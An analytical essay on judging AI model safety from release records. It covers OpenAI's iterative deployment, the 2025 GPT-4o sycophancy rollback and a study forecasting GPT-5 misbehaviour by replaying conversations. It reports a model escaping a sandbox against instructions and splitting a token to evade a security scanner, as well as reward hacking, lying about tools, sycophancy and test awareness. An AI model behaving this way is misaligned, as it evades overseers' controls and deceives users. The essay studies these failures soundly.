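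The doubts may not be independent. If all ten rest on the same worry, such as that the developer's safety tests miss some kind of failure, they could be right or wrong together, and the probability that no step reduced safety could be as high as 95%. If at most one of the doubts can be right, it is 50%. The 60% is also not the probability that the tenth update is as safe as the original, because one bad step may be small and later improvements may more than make up for it.

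Engineers have traditionally seen a long series of small changes as a strength. Littlewood and Strigini describe how designers of physical systems change one weak part at a time and leave each design in operation long enough to build a convincing record. In principle, this could turn an ordinary product into an extremely dependable one. But reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't built for it. Software is worse in this respect, because in some large systems that have already been fixed many times, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

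AI developers don't always wait for a convincing safety record before releasing the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 133 days after its previous best model. That may be plenty of time to find failures that show up within a conversation, because a popular model has an enormous number of conversations in that period. It is less likely to be enough to find harms that take months to appear, such as a gradual effect on people's mental health.

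Small increases also add up. If a developer dismisses a 2% rise in some failure rate as negligible in each of ten successive releases, the rate ends up 22% higher, even though every release looked fine compared with the one before. The EU criteria permit something like this, because a signatory may disregard minor increases in capability, and a model that has passed the full risk assessment can become the reference for the next one.

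A developer can avoid most of the problem by comparing each new version with a fixed early version as well as with its immediate predecessor. Ten small increases then appear as one large increase, and the developer has to rely on one uncertain comparison instead of ten. To do this, the developer has to keep the old model and tests working, because scores published in different system cards are often not comparable.

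## Learning from deployment as a way to prepare for the next release

Some evidence about a new version exists only once people are using it. OpenAI uses a method it calls iterative deployment to learn from this evidence. It releases a model, monitors how it is used, corrects problems and applies what it learned to the next model's training and tests. If the method works, a past failure adds a case to the developer's record and also leads the developer to make a repeat less likely.

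### From GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI first tried something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. Because OpenAI feared misuse, it released four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that misuse of the second-largest model could still change its plan for the largest.

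OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* shows how the smaller models informed the decision to release the largest one. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. Because the largest model scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI became more inclined to release it. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some.

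OpenAI later described the practice as a way to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing weaker systems first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". In 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company no longer expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. It argued that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

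As of 2026, learning from deployment begins before release. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before launching GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored use by the company's own staff, with the option to pause or roll back, and wider access only after the company has turned the failures it saw into new tests and safeguards.

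### The argument in four premises

OpenAI does not set out its argument formally, but it seems to need these premises:

1. Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
2. The same failures, or similar ones, would recur in later models if nobody corrected them.
3. The developer can correct them before they do serious harm.
4. Releases are far enough apart for the developer to learn from one before the next.

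There is good evidence that real use reveals new failures. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's answers because past propaganda campaigns had involved long articles. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations.

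In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) explain why better testing before release would still miss some problems. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. Some failures arise only when the model interacts with other systems or when attackers try something new, and some harms take a long time to develop. People also find ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to tools, so in its second year a model may be able to do things that nobody could have tested before launch.

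### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

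In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

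By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it had a routine for reviewing them. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with misuse by malicious users, which OpenAI had also learned to focus on in the GPT-3 years. Its staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but no launch test measured it. The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test with a small group of users, though an A/B test based on what users like is a poor way to detect flattery.

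Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted its numbers over their impressions, which it now considers the wrong decision.

Counting past updates would not have helped much. After five updates without a withdrawal, the rule for short records gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%, that the next one will be withdrawn, whatever it contains. The testers' unease, which OpenAI knew about before launch, was evidence about this particular update.

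Afterwards OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results were good.

### Whether the lesson carried over

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, 101 days after the rollback began. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

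OpenAI therefore applied the lesson to both its tests and its training. The figures also support the premise that failures recur, since between a quarter and a third of the sycophancy remained after OpenAI trained against it.

Problems closely related to sycophancy took longer. In May, OpenAI had named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns about the withdrawn update, but in August it was still working on ways to measure them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results from the new tests in October. Only 51% of responses from the August version of ChatGPT's default model were acceptable on emotional reliance, and 27% were acceptable in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. An updated model, launched on 3 October, scored 98% and 93%.

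These tests again use hard cases rather than ordinary conversations. Choosing cases that earlier models failed may also slightly exaggerate the improvement, because some of those failures probably happened by chance and would not recur on a second attempt. Still, OpenAI knew about the concern in May and released a new flagship in August without a benchmark for it.

Meanwhile, the GPT-5 system card shows that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the exploitation failures to be of low severity. Correcting one failure is therefore only weak evidence that the new model is no worse overall.

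### A model that kept trying

In the 2026 case, OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods. Only OpenAI staff were using it, so this was not a release, but the company presents the episode as iterative deployment at an earlier stage.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. After about an hour, it found a vulnerability, got out and submitted its entry.

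In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

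Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle like this. The previous-rate baseline for sandbox escapes would therefore have been close to zero, and badly wrong. The earlier models had a clean record partly because they gave up easily, so that record was little evidence of how strong the sandbox was. This is the clearest exception to the premise that failures recur, since a later model failed in a way its predecessors had not.

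OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, far fewer than in deployment simulation. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out before running.

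The replay is evidence that OpenAI fixed the failures it had seen. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because the safeguards were a response to these same incidents. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access, but such a short record is weak evidence about the months ahead.

### Correcting failures in time

Once a developer notices a problem, it can restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, ban certain uses or shut the model down completely, according to O'Brien and colleagues. All of these responses require the developer to keep control of the model. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it ran the service and still had the previous version.

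A developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that define it, after publishing them. It can also lose control of the weights by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

A developer cannot always undo what its model has done, even if it fully controls the model. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised contest entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The entry's spread was harmless because it contained only a faster way to train a small model, but stolen data would do harm if it spread this way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

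The premise about time is weaker than it was. OpenAI spent nine months on GPT-2's staged release. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, and wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that some later systems might need longer. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

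In 2025, OpenAI took about three days to notice the sycophancy and 101 days from the rollback to release GPT-5, a flagship trained against it. The update that improved responses to people in distress came 158 days after the rollback, eight weeks after GPT-5's release. With a gap of 133 days, as before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have time to apply what it learned about sycophancy to the next flagship, but not what it learned about mental health.

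Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that he thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this would suit OpenAI, whose new systems may differ a great deal from the old ones. The GPT-4o case partly supports him. The update was small and still failed, but it was easy to reverse. OpenAI does not assume that there will always be enough time, and writes in *Built for broad benefit* that the world should be able to slow frontier development when needed so that safety can keep pace.

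### Failures that allow no second attempt

A developer can learn by trial and error only if it and everyone else survive the errors. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes this objection. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of superhuman AI, and the piece gives one author's views.) The author argues that nobody is obliged to run an experiment in the name of science if it might kill everyone, and that a company that believes its product could cause human extinction should have to show beforehand that it won't.

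A clean release record does little to show how likely the next release is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has made 20 launches without one. If the risk were 0.1% per launch, the chance of such a record would be 98%. If the risk were 2%, twenty times higher, the chance would still be 67%. The record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

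OpenAI replies that weaker systems come first, so people encounter problems while the stakes are lower. For models with unacceptable risks, it says it may restrict access to trusted users, work in constrained environments or release only the model's outputs. It also accepts that the balance could shift against continuous deployment. The reply is reasonable if milder failures come before dangerous ones. The long-running model is some evidence that they do, since its escape from the sandbox was mostly harmless and gave OpenAI a warning. But earlier models gave no such warning, and nothing in the record guarantees that the first failure of a new kind will be mild.

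People also disagree about what to conclude when a release leads to no known misuse. In 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of caution out of proportion to the system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the company had released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons at each stage, which was already iterative deployment. Nolan reports that Brundage worried OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back. The absence of known misuse can't settle the argument, because we would expect it whether the precautions were unnecessary or effective.

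### Failures that nobody noticed

A release record contains only the failures that someone detected. In 2022 OpenAI asked which kinds of safety incident it might still be failing to detect, and the question remains open. The GPT-4o update was so flattering that the problem was clear within days. A version half as flattering might have stayed in use for months and been recorded as a success.

Changes in detection can also make a falling rate of misbehavior look like a rising one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every million conversations, and its developer catches 20% of the cases. The next model misbehaves in 50 of every million, but a better monitor catches 60%. The recorded rate rises from 20 to 30 per million, although the true rate has halved. A forecaster who compares incident counts from before and after OpenAI introduced its new monitor would face this problem.

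A developer can estimate some of what it misses by comparing the results of two independent detection methods, as ecologists do when they count animals. Suppose users report 40 failures and an automated monitor finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The users caught two-thirds of the monitor's cases. If they also caught two-thirds of all cases, there were 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both methods missed about 10. The real number is probably higher, because failures that are hard for users to notice are often hard for a monitor to detect too. O'Brien and colleagues add that skilled attackers, and possibly the models themselves, may learn to evade monitoring.

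### What the frequency means after a fix

When a developer successfully reduces a problem, the old model's rate overstates how often the problem will occur in the next model. A forecast of GPT-5's sycophancy based on GPT-4o's rate would have been 3.2 times the actual rate for free users and 4 times for paying users. The two models are not exchangeable in the sense used earlier, because OpenAI acted to reduce sycophancy between the releases.

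A forecaster can instead look at how well past fixes worked. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Sycophancy fell by 69% to 75% with GPT-5, and the October 2025 update reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. If the next fix works about as well, 18% to 35% of the problem will remain. For the invented model that deceived users in 8 of every 100,000 conversations, the forecast after a fix would be about 1.4 to 2.8 per 100,000. That is a better guess than 8, but it is based on only three results, which OpenAI measured in different ways and chose to publish. OpenAI may have left failed fixes out of its system cards.

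The fix may also change the measurement more than the behaviour. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the fall in obvious flattery but warns that training against it may eventually produce flattery that people don't recognise. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward, so a low score on a similar test could partly reflect what the scoring system fails to detect. Measuring real traffic doesn't solve this if it relies on the same sort of grader. A developer would learn more from a test kept out of training, with human judges who know what subtle flattery looks like.

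## A test on four GPT-5 releases: predicting misbehaviour from earlier traffic

OpenAI's deployment simulation predicts how a new model will treat its users by having it reply in conversations that people had with the last model. Williams and colleagues tested it on the GPT-5 series and compared it with the previous-rate baseline, which predicts that the last model's rates of misbehaviour will repeat. Both methods use the release record, but only the simulation adds the new model's own replies, so any gain over the baseline comes from testing the new model.

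### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. The developer adds anything important to its list, fixes a grading procedure for each behaviour and counts how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
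5. After release, the developer applies the same grading procedure to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the method can't show how users would respond or how the conversation would continue. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

### The data and the frozen forecasts

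The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Four models allow three forecasts, one for each model after the first.

The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business accounts, the coding tool Codex and software that calls the models directly. Rates of misbehaviour may be quite different in the traffic they excluded.

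The test covered 20 behaviours. Eleven involve content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate, harassment, help with violent crime and replies that encourage emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, simulated or real. OpenAI had validated these graders for its system cards, but if a grader misses half the cases of misbehaviour in both the simulated and the real replies, the forecast can still match the outcome perfectly. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its graders' labels, which may differ from the actual misbehaviour.

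GPT-5.4 is the strictest test. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, just before the launch. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made all the forecasts in the main analysis before seeing the results, but not all of them before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are backtests.

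The team registered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4:

- Simulation forecasts better than the previous-rate baseline.
- Simulation forecasts better than Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

### Against the last model's rate

The results did not support the first hypothesis. Simulation was closer than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). These are some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

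| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

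The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become three times as common, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate. It also forecast that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

For the formal test, the team used a score based on how probable each forecast makes the observed count. If *K* of *N* replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

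−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is the rate that actually occurs. Like the Brier score, this score gives a forecaster no reason to misstate her beliefs. The team subtracted the baseline's score from the simulation's for each behaviour and averaged the 20 differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The team therefore recalculated the average for all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of plus and minus signs. In 66% of them, the average favoured simulation at least as much as the real result did.

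This score gives most weight to common behaviours. Simulation was 65 points behind over all 20 behaviours, where a point is one hundred-thousandth. It was 100 behind on fabricated facts, 57 behind on calculator hacking and 97 ahead on lying about tools, while the differences on the other 17 almost cancelled out. The April registration mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With that mistake, simulation was ahead on average (p = 0.20). Correcting one number reversed the result, so the test can't show that either method is better or that they are equally good.

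The forecasts can be compared more simply by how many times too high or too low each one was. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of 1.47 for simulation and 1.53 for the baseline, but the worst error was a factor of 21 for simulation and about 5 for the baseline.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and actual rates, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline.

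### When rates change

Simulation did much better on behaviours whose rates had changed. It was closer than the baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The last model's rate is a strong forecast when rates change little, as they did for nearly half of these behaviours.

Part of this pattern follows from how the behaviours are grouped. A forecast of no change has to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group, and by less than that for every behaviour in the second. Before launch, a developer knows only how much change the simulation forecasts, not which group a behaviour will fall into. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, but it was closer than the old rate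 to the actual rate for only four of them. For three of the other four, the simulation forecast a fall and the rate rose.

Among the behaviours whose rates changed, the simulation forecast three less accurately than the old rate did. These appear to be calculator hacking, emotional reliance, and replies that reinforce delusions or mania. In each case the simulation predicted a fall from the old rate, but the real rate rose. The last two are the mental-health concerns that OpenAI had been working on since the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, and emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common.

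### Which way a rate will move

Before a launch, a developer may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse than about its exact rate. The previous-rate baseline can't predict the direction of a change, so Williams and colleagues compared simulation with Challenging Prompts, which cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three launches, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

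| Release | Rates that changed by 1.5× or more | Direction right, simulation | Direction right, Challenging Prompts | Simulation closer than the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 9 |

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the launch with blind forecasts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, because every model had a perfect score on that test and the researchers counted ties as misses. If we include small changes, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Simulation still looks better at predicting direction, and it was right for 84% of the large changes across all tracked behaviours.

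The results for exact rates are harder to interpret. To turn a Challenging Prompts score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of the scores and real rates of three earlier models. A line has two parameters, so three points hardly constrain it. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, and from this the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. Simulation was more accurate for 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and doesn't count this result as confirmation of the second hypothesis. With the forecasts from before the launch, the p-value was 0.13.

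The 92% has received more attention than the comparison with the simplest baseline, the last model's rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* includes the 92% among its main results but doesn't mention the baseline. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), compares simulation with the baseline only for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Neither piece mentions that simulation failed to beat the baseline overall.

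The same data suggest a starting value for the no-worse belief, an assessor's probability that the new version fails no more often than the old one. For disallowed content, 14 of the 27 failure rates rose from one GPT-5 model to the next, eight of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Some of the small rises are probably noise. Even so, an assessor who knew nothing else about the next model in this series should have put the probability that it was no worse in a given category at only about 50%. A probability of 90% or 95% would have required strong evidence about the new model.

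### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. This is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four deployments.

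When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking. This is good evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, even one that never appeared in the old model's replies. But it is a single case, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, according to OpenAI.

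Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous-rate baseline forecast 11.0, which was too low by a factor of about 3. A developer that trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was becoming three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

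The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. The threshold of about 3 in 100,000 comes from the sample size. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten such behaviours, which makes the total chance of missing any of them at most 5%. They also assumed that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times or more, and calculator hacking is the only case relevant to that assumption.

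A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times per billion replies. For known behaviours, OpenAI doesn't expect simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, so rare failures need other methods.

### Two sources of error

A simulation can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently from how they talked to the old one. Once GPT-5.4 had been released, the researchers could separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write R(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's users, and R(5.4) for its real rate. Then

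R(5.4→5.2) / R(5.4) = [R(5.4→5.2) / R(5.4→5.4)] × [R(5.4→5.4) / R(5.4)]

The left side is the full forecast error. The first bracket keeps the model and software the same and changes only the conversations, so it measures the effect of that change. In the second bracket, the conversations come from the same deployment, so it measures how unrealistic the replay is. The two errors can partly cancel if one is positive and the other negative.

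Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can reduce such errors by improving its software, unlike errors caused by changes in what users ask.

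A developer can also measure this error before a launch by having the old model replay its own conversations. For GPT-5.2, the replay gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, a third below the real rate of 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, almost unchanged from GPT-5.2's simulated rate. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates would have given 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4.

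Applying this correction to all nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4 gives a typical error (the geometric mean) of 1.39, compared with 1.48 for the uncorrected simulation and 1.64 for the previous model's real rate. This suggests that the previous model's real rate and the simulation are more useful together than either is alone, but the evidence is only nine rates from one launch, and the correction makes some forecasts worse.

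The small effect of changed conversations may not carry over to other launches. All four models belonged to one series and served the same product, so people had little reason to start using them in new ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a large, sudden change in affordances. If a new model can work unattended for days, its predecessor's conversations will contain few such tasks to replay.

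### Rates that drift within one deployment

The previous-rate baseline assumes that the last model has a single rate, but the rate varied from week to week within a deployment. For the median behaviour, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the behaviours that varied most.

Users' requests change over time, and OpenAI also updates the system prompt and other settings while a model is in use. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of these changes. A forecast based on the previous model's rate in its first month may differ from one based on its rate in its last week. If a rate falls by 20% after a launch, the developer also can't assume that the new model caused the fall.

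The researchers sampled from a long period to get a wider range of conversations, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. Their GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January 2026, 40 days before the GPT-5.4 measurements began.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the test a poor guide to its behaviour after release. Simulation should reduce this problem because it uses real conversations. To check, Williams and colleagues examined GPT-5.2 in real traffic, simulated traffic and a range of conventional tests.

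| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, called the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned that this might be an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

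Simulated traffic was far closer to real traffic than the conventional tests were. The contrast in the first row is partly because some of the tests are easy to identify. One consisted of mathematics competition questions, and the copy of GPT-5.2 seemed to rely on obvious signs such as exam-style wording. When it misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

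The other two rows depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would exclude cases where it recognised a test without writing this down. This also affects the forecasts, because the graders detect most kinds of deception by reading the model's reasoning.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. The files and services will have changed since the original task, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

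Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. To make the imitation realistic, they gave the simulating model four things:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could safely run commands
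- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a version of GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars.

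This shows that the replay can be realistic, but it does not yet show that the replay can forecast. The team had improved the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might find differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to see what an auditor could do. WildChat's users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

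The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, significantly more often than chance. This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were at least a year old when GPT-5 came out and involved much weaker models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for deception and similar behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

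An auditor could use WildChat to compare models from several developers, which nobody can do with one company's private records. But the researchers checked the WildChat forecasts only for OpenAI's models, and the forecasts may be less accurate for other developers' models because the conversations come from users of OpenAI's. The auditor would also need the developer's real rates to check a forecast. Without them, she can't use the previous-rate baseline either, so even a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 may be better than what she had.

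### The forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts of this kind, but hasn't yet published a full check of one for a later model. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI forecast rates from GPT-5.4's traffic and called the method experimental, with "significant biases" in some of its estimates. By the time GPT-5.6 came out in July, the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison of these forecasts with what happened to be feasible, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which the company promises to make such checks a priority.

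Harassment shows how large the effect of such changes can be. In its April card, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce about 56 cases per 100,000 replies. In its July card, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The second figure is 85% lower, but OpenAI's simulations found no significant difference in harassment between the models, so most of the fall seems to come from how harassment was measured. A previous-rate baseline from the April card would have been useless here, even if the models had barely changed.

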